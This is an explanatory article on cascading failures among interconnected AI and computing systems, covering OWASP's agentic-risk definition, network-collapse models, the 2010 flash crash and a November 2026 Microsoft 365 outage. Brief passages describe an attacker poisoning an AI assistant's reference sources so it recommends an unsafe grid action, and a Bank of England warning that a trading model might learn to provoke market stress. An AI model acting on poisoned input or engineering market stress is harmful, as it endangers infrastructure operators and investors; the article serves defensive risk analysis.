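# Cascading failures across interconnected AI systems, and why reliability at scale is hard to coordinate

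## What a cascading failure is, and how the AI systems of different organisations are connected

In a cascading failure, one part of a system breaks down and causes other parts to break down, which then bring down more. Power grids are the classic example. When one line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which overload in turn. Similar failures occur in computer networks and among banks that owe one another money. Cascading failures now matter for artificial intelligence because few AI systems work alone. An insurer's claims assistant, for example, may be a language model that a second company runs on a third company's computers, and the documents it reads may be written by a fourth company's software.

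The company that runs the model is a provider, a company whose AI model or computing service others call. The insurer is the deploying organisation, which puts the assistant to use and is responsible for what it does. An assistant that does more than reply to questions is an AI agent, a language model inside a software loop that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Coupling is any link through which the state of one system changes the state of another.

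### Cascade, common cause and coincidence

Engineers often use a narrower definition. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, uses the term only for failures that grow over time through positive feedback. Its simplest example involves no AI, only two clusters of servers, A and B. Cluster A is handling 1,000 requests a second when B fails, and B's traffic raises A's load to 1,200. A's servers run out of memory or processor time and crash or answer too late, so A successfully answers well under 1,000 requests a second, fewer than before B failed. If the software that distributes traffic then sends A's share to other clusters, they overload as well, and the whole service can be down within a couple of minutes.

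Suppose instead that A and B are in the same building and the power goes out. Both stop, but neither stopped the other. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they depend on the same thing. If a disk fault stops A on the same afternoon that a mistyped setting stops B, the two failures are a coincidence.

In a cascade, system A would have kept running if system B had. In a common-cause failure, such as a power cut that hits both, saving B would not have helped A. Both kinds of failure can take down supposedly independent providers on the same morning, so an outsider cannot tell from the timing which one occurred. Engineers can stop a cascade by cutting the link between the systems, while a common cause calls for a second power supply or a second building. Real incidents mix the two, as when a power cut takes down one provider and its customers all switch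 at once to another and overload it. The automatic switch from a failed system to a substitute is called failover, and it can turn a common-cause failure into the first step of a cascade.

### The definition for AI agents

Security specialists also apply the term "cascading failure" to AI agents. In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of serious software risks, issued its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) says drew on more than 100 experts. Cascading failures are the eighth entry. *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by a co-lead of the list (Sotiropoulos, 2026), uses the release-candidate definition, in which a single fault or malicious event spreads across interlinked agents, "amplifying harm through chained autonomous actions". In the accompanying example, an agent that monitors a company's network mistakes harmless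 traffic for the start of a coordinated attack. Other defence agents trust the alert and follow their automated procedures, causing an outage by isolating parts of the network and shutting down services.

*OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, an SC Media article produced with OWASP, adds the symptoms from the full list: rapid spread, spread between customers of a shared service, and feedback loops that repeatedly trigger the same unsafe action.

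It is harder to say how often cascading failures happen outside examples. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced OWASP's list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and named a real incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten risks, but none for cascading failures. Incident catalogues do not settle the question either, because their definitions vary. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) files 451 of its 487 records under OWASP's ten headings, and it counts a failure as cascading if a fault spreads beyond its origin, across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet, even if the harm does not grow. An error that one agent passes to a second, and that goes no further, would therefore meet the registry's definition but not Google's. The headings also overlap, with 350 of the records filed under more than one, and the registry presents them as an index of mechanisms, without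 claiming to show how common or severe each risk is.

### Four kinds of link

The simplest link between two organisations' AI systems is a call, in which one system sends a request and waits for the reply, as when the insurer's assistant calls the provider's model. Sotiropoulos notes that standard protocols now also let agents call tools and other agents that third parties offer over the internet. A slow call can do more damage than one that visibly fails, because the caller holds memory and connections open while it waits. Google describes a case in which a badly tuned program at the front of a service runs short of processor time, so requests take longer and more of them pile up in memory. That leaves less memory for the cache, which stores recent answers, so more requests pass through to the systems behind, and these run out of capacity too. Google's engineers warn that it might be very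 hard to connect the crash at the back with the shrunken cache at the front, particularly when the two components have different owners. They were writing about teams, and separate companies usually see even less of each other's systems.

Two organisations can also depend on the same thing without either knowing of the other. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO, list what an AI system may depend on: data sources, model weights, document collections, software libraries, cloud providers, hardware and the channels that deliver updates. According to the survey, a compromise in any of these can expose organisations that are otherwise independent. The shared part may be small. Dozens of frameworks for building agents reach their language models through a single package, LiteLLM, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection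 still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, divide an AI system into eleven layers, from hardware and power at the bottom to agents at the top. They expect failures to travel upward more often than downward, because the upper layers cannot work without the lower ones. A fault in a data centre can therefore reach every agent that depends on it, whoever built the agent.

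Organisations can also be connected by the model they use. In a model monoculture, many organisations rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, counts this as a risk factor for cascades because agents with the same blind spots are worse at correcting a faulty input. Having one agent check another's work is therefore less useful than an organisation may expect if both agents use the same model.

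The third link exists wherever one system reads what another has written. Errors can spread through this link even when both systems are running normally. For example, one agent puts a wrong figure in a well-formed report, and the agent that reads the report takes the figure as fact. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical AI agents, describes errors that become another agent's trusted input and compound until the final output no longer reflects what any single agent could do. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, such errors spread without any signal and their consequences often widen at each step, partly because agents tend to lose track of the overall objective, so nobody checks the result against it.

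Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical failure on an electricity grid in which each step is ordinary. An operator uses a vendor's AI assistant that draws on manuals, fault tickets and bulletins. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but appears to follow procedure. A tired human operator accepts it, and neighbouring systems come under strain. Other automated tools reuse the same wrong information, which delays the repair.

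The last kind of link needs no message or contract. Two systems act in a shared environment, such as a market, and each responds to changes the other makes there. If one trading program sells because the price is falling, its sale pushes the price down further, which can lead a second program that tracks only the price to sell too. Xing and Lin stress that such loops can arise even when every agent behaves as its designers intended, since no agent observes the whole system. This kind of link is therefore the hardest to find by inspecting the systems one at a time. It also won't appear in a list of an organisation's suppliers, because the other traders in a market are not suppliers.

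### The arithmetic of chains

Calls and handoffs form chains, and chains are less reliable than their members. If a task needs n services to work at the same time, and their failures are independent, the availability of the whole is the product of the separate availabilities:

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

A chain of ten services works only when all ten do. If each service is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 9 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the services fail independently, the chain is available 0.999¹⁰ of the time, or about 99.0%, which comes to 87 hours of downtime a year. To bring the chain back to 99.9%, each service would need to be available 99.99% of the time, with less than an hour of downtime a year.

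The same multiplication applies to work that passes from agent to agent. If each of twenty handoffs succeeds 99% of the time, all twenty succeed about 82% of the time. With better agents that succeed at 99.9% of handoffs, the figure rises to 98%. Alternatively, a check that caught and repaired half of the errors at each step would raise the original 82% to about 90%.

The effect of assuming that failures are independent depends on how the parts are connected. For ten services in a chain, independence is close to the worst case. The chain would be down for 87.6 hours a year if the failures never overlapped, hardly more than the 87 above, and for only 9 hours if all ten services always failed at the same moments. But these figures apply only if each service stays at 99.9% availability. In a cascade, one service's failure adds to the downtime of the others, so the availability that operators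 measured in quiet times no longer applies.

The value of a backup depends almost entirely on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose an organisation can use either of two providers, each available 99.9% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down for one millionth of the year, or about 32 seconds. If both rent space in a data centre that is down 0.05% of the time, the organisation has neither provider for at least 4.4 hours a year, about 500 times as long. The organisation could not tell this from either provider's own availability figure.

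### Two networks that need each other

In a chain, dependence runs in one direction, but many real systems depend on each other. Power stations, for example, rely on computers to control them, and those computers run on the stations' electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) works out how mutual dependence affects a network's strength.

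Their model has two networks of equal size, each with randomly linked nodes. Every node is paired with exactly one node in the other network, and the two depend on each other, so if either fails, both do. The cascade starts with the removal of a random share of the first network's nodes, along with their partners. This cuts some of the remaining nodes off from the largest connected cluster, and those nodes stop working, like power stations disconnected from the grid. Their partners in the other network stop too. That breaks up the second network, which takes more nodes out of the first, and the process goes back and forth until no more nodes fail.

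The mathematics comes down to one small change. Let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive the initial blow, and w the share still working at the end. For a single random network,

w = p(1 − e^(−kw))

where the bracket is the probability that a node has at least one link into the working cluster. In the coupled pair a node needs such a link in both networks, so the bracket appears squared:

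w = p(1 − e^(−kw))²

In the single network, w shrinks smoothly to nothing as p falls to 1/k. The square rules out such a gentle ending. When w is small the right-hand side is much smaller still, so a small working cluster cannot sustain itself. At p = 2.4554/k the share of working nodes stands at 1.2564/k, and with any further loss it drops to zero. Solving both equations for an average of four links per node gives these figures:

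| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network breaks up after losing 75% of its nodes, while the pair breaks up after losing about 39%. At a loss of 20% the two look much alike, so early damage gives little warning of collapse. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) treats sudden collapse as characteristic of interdependent networks in general, whereas isolated networks fail gradually. The outcome is uncertain close to the threshold. When Buldyrev and colleagues simulated networks of 128,000 nodes just below it, some runs settled with a large working cluster, while others with the same settings fell apart completely.

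A second result is that, among coupled networks with the same average number of links per node, those with the most uneven distribution of links were the most fragile. Such networks have hubs, which are nodes with very many links. Hubs make a single network more robust, since a random failure will probably miss them, but in a coupled pair a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it.

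The 39% should not be read as a forecast for AI systems. The model removes nodes at random, whereas attackers choose their targets, and a fault in a popular component affects all its users at once. The model's one-to-one dependence fits even less well, because thousands of organisations may call one provider, and the provider keeps working when one of them fails. A deploying organisation that can switch to a substitute also depends only partly on its provider. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found that such weaker coupling makes the collapse gradual instead of abrupt, in a later paper cited by *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018). The model also leaves out load and repair, so it cannot represent an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has passed. It still applies to testing, because an organisation that tests its own network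 in isolation will overestimate the damage it can survive if the systems it relies on also rely on it.

### Who pays for reliability

Protection against cascading failures costs money, and the organisation that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Economists call the rest an externality, a cost or benefit of one party's choice that falls on others. Suppose a provider has a 10% chance each year of an outage that would cost it 2 million dollars and the organisations that depend on it 18 million. A backup system that removed the risk would cost 1 million dollars a year and prevent an expected loss of 2 million. Only 200,000 dollars of that expected loss is the provider's, so if it counts only its own losses, it should not buy the backup. Contracts can require the provider to cover some of its customers' losses, but they protect only the customers who signed them, and an outage also affects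 those customers' own customers.

Cascading failures have already happened in physical infrastructure. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* describes how the Texas winter storm of February 2021 disrupted natural gas production, then the power stations that burn the gas, then the wider grid, the water supply and the petrochemical industry. People died, and no single operator was responsible for the whole chain. Missing information makes the problem worse. *Emergent failure in infrastructure systems* points out that operators of one system often make decisions with little knowledge of the state of the others. For example, an insurer deciding how much to spend on a second provider would need to know which data centres both providers use and how many other companies plan to switch to the same substitute. The right amount for each organisation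 to spend also depends on what the others spend, which makes protection a problem in game theory.

Xing and Lin ask the teams that build the different layers of an AI system to agree on their design assumptions and on how each layer might fail. A manager can order this within one company, but when the layers belong to several companies, any of them can decline. The company with the most to lose from a failure may also have no contract with the company best placed to prevent it.

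## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: trading programs reacting to one another

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell 573 points in five minutes. At 2:47 p.m. in New York it was 9.16% below the previous day's close, according to congressional testimony by the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. Shortly after 3 p.m., prices were back near their earlier level. The episode became known as the flash crash.

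The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was a cascading failure in a shared market. The trading programs belonged to many firms and affected one another only through the orders they placed and the resulting prices. The crash predates today's AI agents, and the program behind the largest sale followed a single fixed rule.

### From 2:32 to 2:45

The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000, and E-minis traded only on an electronic exchange in Chicago run by CME Group. News of the Greek debt crisis had unsettled markets all day. Standing orders to buy E-minis fell from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

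At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. It used an execution algorithm, a program that feeds a large order into the market in small pieces. The program was set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold all the contracts in about twenty minutes. The company had made a sale at least this large within the previous year, but it had traded partly by hand and partly with programs that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

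High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms use programs that buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The E-mini fell about 3% over those four minutes.

With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. These figures imply that the whole market was trading more than 3,500 contracts a second. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, puts the average over the previous three days at about 99 a second, based on every regular trade in the contract during the stock market's opening hours.

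By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the safeguard is meant to prevent a chain reaction of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. The exchange stops matching buyers with sellers if such orders would take the price outside a permitted range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points (roughly half a percent) in either direction. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, and the market reopens with an auction like the one that starts each day.

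Buyers returned during the halt, and when trading resumed at 2:45:33 the price steadied and then rose. The mutual fund company's program kept selling, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising (CME Group, 2010). It was following the same rule as before, but it did little visible damage once there were enough buyers.

### How selling produced more selling

The program sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, which served as a measure of how much the market could absorb. When high-frequency traders resold those contracts to one another, each resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster a minute later even though no new long-term buyer had arrived. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post written the day after the regulators' report came out, identifies this feedback loop as the central part of the regulators' account.

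A simple model gives an idea of its strength. Suppose trading unrelated to the program amounts to B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times before it reaches someone who keeps it. If V is the total volume in one minute, the next minute's volume is

V(next) = B + 0.09 × m × V

If every contract goes straight to a lasting buyer, m is 1, total volume settles at about 1.1 times B, and the program sells about 0.1 B a minute. If m is 5, the program sells about 0.16 B a minute. If m is 10, it sells 0.9 B a minute, nine times as fast as in the first case. Above m = 11.1, volume never settles, and each minute's selling exceeds the last until the order runs out or something breaks the loop. The model leaves out prices and the minute-to-minute changes in B, but it shows how the same 9% rule could be safe on one day and dangerous on another.

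Falling prices created a second feedback loop. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that a person could check the data and the firm's own positions for problems. As prices fell, more of these systems stopped. With fewer buy orders left, the next sale pushed the price down further, triggering other firms' limits and customers' stop orders.

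The crash did not require any firm's program to malfunction. The mutual fund company's program sold in proportion to trading volume. High-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and the systems that stopped trading did so at the limits their owners had set. CME Group said that its controls had also worked as designed. The crash is therefore an instance of the danger that Xing and Lin describe, a harmful loop among agents that each behave as intended. A selling rule that ignored price was a poor choice in such a thin market, but testing the program on its own would not have revealed the problem, which depended on how other firms' programs would respond.

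### From futures to individual shares

On 6 May, arbitrageurs spread the fall from Chicago to the stock exchanges. These traders profit when the same thing has two prices, and their trading normally keeps the markets in line. When the E-mini became cheaper than the shares in its index, they bought E-minis and sold the shares, or sold funds that hold them.

The five-second halt applied only to futures. Prices of individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, because many firms had stopped trading and were still checking their systems. According to the CFTC and SEC, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000.

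Those absurd prices came from stub quotes, which are placeholder orders priced so far from the market that the firms posting them never expected anyone to accept them. Firms required to quote prices at all times could use them to meet that requirement. Once the genuine orders had gone, an ordinary customer's order to sell at the best available price could match a stub quote at one cent.

After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, agreed to cancel trades made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. This repaired much of the worst damage, but the cutoff was arbitrary, and a customer who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price had to accept the loss.

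### The dispute over causes

CME Group objected to the report's emphasis on the mutual fund company's sale. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and the fund company accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest. The exchange also described the orders as legitimate hedging and noted that other traders did not know the size of the full order.

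Both sets of figures can be right because they measure different things. Much of the volume in those minutes came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, so a seller's share of volume understates its effect on the balance between lasting buyers and lasting sellers. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated that, while prices were falling, traders who ended the day as substantial net sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than the equivalent group of buyers bought. The mutual fund company's program sold about 35,000 over much the same period, or roughly the whole gap. This is stronger evidence about the sale's effect than the 5% figure, though it does not prove the market would have held without the sale, since other traders would have behaved differently too.

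The role of high-frequency traders was also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash. They classed 16 as high-frequency traders and about 190 slower accounts as market makers. Both groups buy and sell all day without building up large positions. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. As prices fell, the relation between price changes and holdings stayed much the same as on the earlier days for the high-frequency traders, but changed for the market makers.

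High-frequency traders did not suddenly change their behaviour on 6 May, but their ordinary behaviour may have made the crash worse. On the three calmer days, they made 34% of all sales to standing buy orders, but 55% of such sales in the last 100 contracts before the best available price dropped. They tended to take the last buy orders at the better price, and the pattern was similar on 6 May. In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

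In April 2015, at the request of the United States, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader of E-minis in west London who was suspected of contributing to the crash. Fortune (2015) reported that US regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played a part in it. Sarao was accused of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. According to the Justice Department (2015), he used an automated program to place large sell orders at several prices at once, which made it look as if many more contracts were for sale than really were.

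Prosecutors alleged that on 6 May these layered orders made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders on the exchange. Between 1:33 and 2:45 p.m. New York time, they said, Sarao also placed another 135 large sell orders, for 32,046 contracts, and cancelled 132 of them before anyone could accept them. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao admitted in a settlement that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the exchange's orders on several days, including 6 May, and that the court imposed more than $38 million in penalties and repayments. A judge in Chicago later sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing his extensive help in identifying other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

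The settlement establishes that Sarao manipulated the market, but not how much of the crash he caused. According to prosecutors, his layering program stopped at 2:40, just before the steepest fall began. He had also used such methods on many other days since 2009 without a crash. The CFTC (2015) accused him only of contributing to the market conditions that led to the crash. The study of high-frequency traders cannot show how large his effect was, because its data covered completed trades but not cancelled orders, which were his main tool.

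CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit", and that still fits the evidence best. A large sale, paced by trading volume, hit a thin market as other programs were withdrawing from it. Sarao's false orders probably made the market thinner, but nobody has convincingly measured by how much.

### Why the reconstruction took months

The regulators published a first report, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on 18 May, twelve days after the crash. The SEC had already worked through data on more than 19 billion shares traded that day and on price quotes for over 7,800 securities, at each exchange and for each millisecond, but Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010) called the report's six working hypotheses "not very illuminating". The regulators' staff warned in the report that they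 still had to collect and check data that could change their conclusions. They published the full account on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash.

Investigators could reconstruct trading in futures more easily than trading in shares, because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, whose records identified the account behind each trade. A single company's shares could trade on many exchanges and private venues within the same second. Each venue kept its own records in its own format, and many of those records did not identify the customer behind an order. To learn whether one firm had sold on several exchanges at once, investigators had to gather the separate records and match them.

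Investigators could still miss things even with good records. Sarao's orders were on the futures exchange, where the data were most complete, yet the authorities did not bring charges until 2015.

### Trading halts and price limits

Share prices had not fallen far enough to trigger the market-wide trading halt that existed at the time. Within two weeks the stock exchanges and FINRA proposed halts for individual shares, as the chair of the SEC told Congress. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes on every US exchange. IDC, a body representing mutual fund directors, noted that the halts would be tried first on companies in the S&P 500 and would not apply in the first and last minutes of the trading day. In November 2010 the SEC also banned stub quotes.

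Price limits replaced those single-share halts from 2013. Exchanges may no longer complete a trade in a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, and trading halts only if the price stays at the edge of the band. The SEC also lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again for 15 minutes at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The 7% threshold triggered four halts in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

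A trading halt interrupts the loop and gives people time to check their systems and return with new orders. But halting one product can cause trouble in another if the two depend on each other. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Arbitrageurs who could not trade some of the shares a fund held had trouble judging what the fund was worth, so they were less willing to correct its price. In 2010, CME Group had asked for uniform price limits across shares and futures because a limit in one market is less useful if the selling can move to another. Software engineers use a similar device, the circuit breaker, between computer services.

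### The Consolidated Audit Trail

To avoid another five-month reconstruction, the SEC ordered the creation of a single database of orders and trades in US shares and options. The database, called the Consolidated Audit Trail, follows an order from the moment a broker receives it until it trades or the customer cancels it. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, one of its commissioners compared the database to a Hubble telescope for the securities markets, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* (November 2026). Investigators have also used it for cases other than crashes, including the prosecution of an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other people's orders, according to the same article.

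The database cost far more than the SEC had planned. Its operating costs rose to nearly $250 million a year, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The SEC (2026) attributes the overrun partly to trading volumes much higher than expected. Everyone in the market benefits from a shared record, but exchanges and brokers disagreed over who should pay for it. According to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*, the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the funding arrangement in court and won in 2025.

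The consolidated audit trail also drew objections over privacy. The American Securities Association asked for protection of investors' personal information, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Trade Groups Push for Overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail*, and conservative critics wanted to abolish the database. The SEC has since stopped collecting personally identifiable information for it.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that 29 exchanges and self-regulatory bodies now own jointly. The SEC considers this arrangement hard to manage. Under the plan in *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), exchanges and brokers would report largely the same data as now, but to the SEC or an operator it appoints. The SEC would pay its own costs of running the system with money from Congress. The public has 60 days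 to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the present system stays in place until the SEC adopts a final rule.

To cut costs, the SEC also approved an amendment in March 2026 that lets the database's operators delete data older than three years, as described in *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026). The SEC expects the full set of changes to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. But the authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the flash crash, so investigators in a similar case involving shares might find that the central records had been deleted. The database would not have recorded Sarao's orders anyway, because it covers shares and options but not futures, the market where the crash began.

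### Trading agents built on similar models

Financial authorities now worry that AI could make different firms' programs react in the same way. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, described this danger in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025). Firms using more advanced AI trading strategies might come to hold similar positions and sell at the same time under stress, which would amplify a shock. The committee also warned that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Both warnings were about future risks, not crashes that AI agents had already caused.

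The experimental evidence is more mixed. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, had language models repeat laboratory experiments on herding, in which people copy earlier trades even when their own information points the other way. The models relied more on their own information than the human participants had, which suggests that AI advice could reduce some kinds of herding. But when explicitly told to maximise profit, the models could be led to follow the crowd when that was the best strategy.

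Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market in which language models placed the orders. The models kept to the strategies in their instructions, whether looking for undervalued shares or following price trends. The market produced both bubbles and sensible prices. Because the models' behaviour depended so heavily on their instructions, firms that give their agents similar prompts could trade alike.

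Neither experiment recreated the conditions of 2010, when programs made thousands of trades a second and buyers nearly vanished. The experiments show that language models can herd or trade alike in some settings, but they do not establish how likely a crash is in a real market. Using different models would not remove the risk, even if those models shared few mistakes. The programs in the flash crash followed quite different strategies, and the losses grew because one program's sales changed the volumes and prices that the others responded to.

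## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026: overload passed from server to server

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, lost access to their mailboxes. Exchange Online is part of Microsoft 365, a subscription package that also includes the Outlook email app, Teams for chat and meetings, and the AI assistant Copilot. The main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC (11:20 a.m. in New York) to 16:10 UTC the next day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

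The failure was in Microsoft's network gateway, a large group of servers that receive users' connections and route them to the right service. Unlike the trading programs in the flash crash, these servers all belonged to one company, yet its engineers needed most of a day to restore the gateway.

On 16 November Microsoft released a preliminary post-incident report (MO1550821) explaining what failed, why, and what the company would change. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for Copilot, posted a summary the same day. A full report followed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026).

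### A hidden defect, extra traffic and missing servers

Lamanna traced the outage to a defect in Microsoft's software fix for the gateway servers, which the company began installing in July. Under certain loads, the defect caused lock contention, in which many tasks stall while they wait for the same shared resource, as iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains.

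Lock contention was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, because they run more tasks at once and more of those tasks end up waiting. Microsoft's load tests tended to use weaker machines with fewer cores, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The company had installed the fix gradually over several weeks to catch problems before they reached everyone. Gradual installation works best when a fault appears soon after the change, but this defect did no visible harm for more than three months.

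Microsoft runs two gateway systems so that many of its services can move from one to the other when something goes wrong. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, about 15 hours before the outage, an automated system moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also served Exchange Online, according to El Cronista's (2026) account of the final report. Lamanna described such failovers as a normal part of operations.

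An unrelated problem the day before had already taken nearly 14% of that gateway's server capacity out of service. Lamanna said this loss alone would have had no effect because the gateway had enough spare capacity. But with Teams traffic added, and US traffic at its daily peak, requests began to pile up and servers stopped responding.

### How the overload spread

When a server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic management system sends its users to other servers, which usually hides the failure. On 12 November, this gave the remaining servers more work, which made them more likely to hit the same defect. *Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability*, a set of slides from Saarland Informatics Campus, calls a load balancer (the software that shares out traffic) a "laser of death" when it does this, moving from one healthy server to the next.

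The outage had features of both a common-cause failure and a cascade. Every server with the July fix had the same defect, and when one stopped, its work shifted to the others.

An example with invented numbers shows how two changes can be harmless separately and dangerous together. Suppose a service has 100 identical servers, each at 70% of its capacity. The total work would then fill 70 servers. If 14 servers are lost, the remaining 86 run at 81%. If traffic instead rises by 15% with all 100 servers working, they also run at about 81%. If both happen, the work would fill 80.5 servers, and the load on each of the 86 is

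80.5 / 86 = 94%

With N servers left, the load on each is 80.5/N:

| Servers working | Load on each |
|---|---|
| 86 | 94% |
| 85 | 95% |
| 84 | 96% |
| 83 | 97% |
| 82 | 98% |
| 81 | 99% |
| 80 | 101% |
| 40 | 201% |
| 20 | 403% |

After six more losses, the remaining servers have more work than they can do, even if nothing else goes wrong. Each loss adds more to the load on the remaining servers than the one before. A defect that stalls servers before they reach full capacity would start the cascade sooner. If servers stalled at 95.5% of capacity, for example, two more losses would be enough.

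According to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, Lamanna wrote that servers across the fleet hit the defect in less than two hours, and that more than 80% of servers were unresponsive at the lowest point. That wording doesn't limit the figure to one region, but in El Cronista's account of the final report, it applies to servers in North America. The final report came later and was more detailed, so the North American figure may be more exact, though a single news account does not settle this. Several outlets reported that 80% of servers failed within two hours, but Lamanna's two hours referred to the spread of the defect's effects, and the summary gave no time for the lowest point.

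### Why the safeguards did not contain it

The gateway consists of thousands of partitions, which Microsoft calls capacity units, grouped into regions. Barriers between them are meant to keep a failure in one place. According to ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026), Lamanna said that a separate issue prevented the barriers from stopping the cascade, but did not describe the issue. Traffic from failing servers therefore went to healthy ones elsewhere in the world.

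Partitioning servers into small groups makes each group less able to absorb losses, which helps explain why operators may want to share traffic widely. If a group of 20 servers loses three and cannot send work elsewhere, the load on the other 17 rises by 18%. In a shared pool of 100, losing three raises the load by only 3%. Small groups are therefore more likely to fail than a single large pool, but each failure affects only some users instead of everyone.

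Restarting the servers did not solve the problem at first. WOKV's *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) quotes Lamanna as saying that each one was "immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic" as it came back. In the example above, if only 20 of the 100 servers are running, they can handle about a quarter of the normal traffic, so an operator must hold back the rest or bring back at least 81 servers at nearly the same time.

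That calculation leaves out the backlog. If nobody gives up during a complete one-hour outage, 80.5 server-hours of work are waiting when it ends. Even with all 100 servers running, only 19.5 are free to clear it, which takes about four hours. Many people do give up when a page fails to load, but mail servers keep trying. According to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*, mail servers outside Microsoft kept retrying undelivered messages, so each restored server received queued mail as soon as it came online. Microsoft extended its time limit for retrying messages from 24 to 48 hours, which helped prevent lost mail, but Exchange Online still had to deliver all the queued messages.

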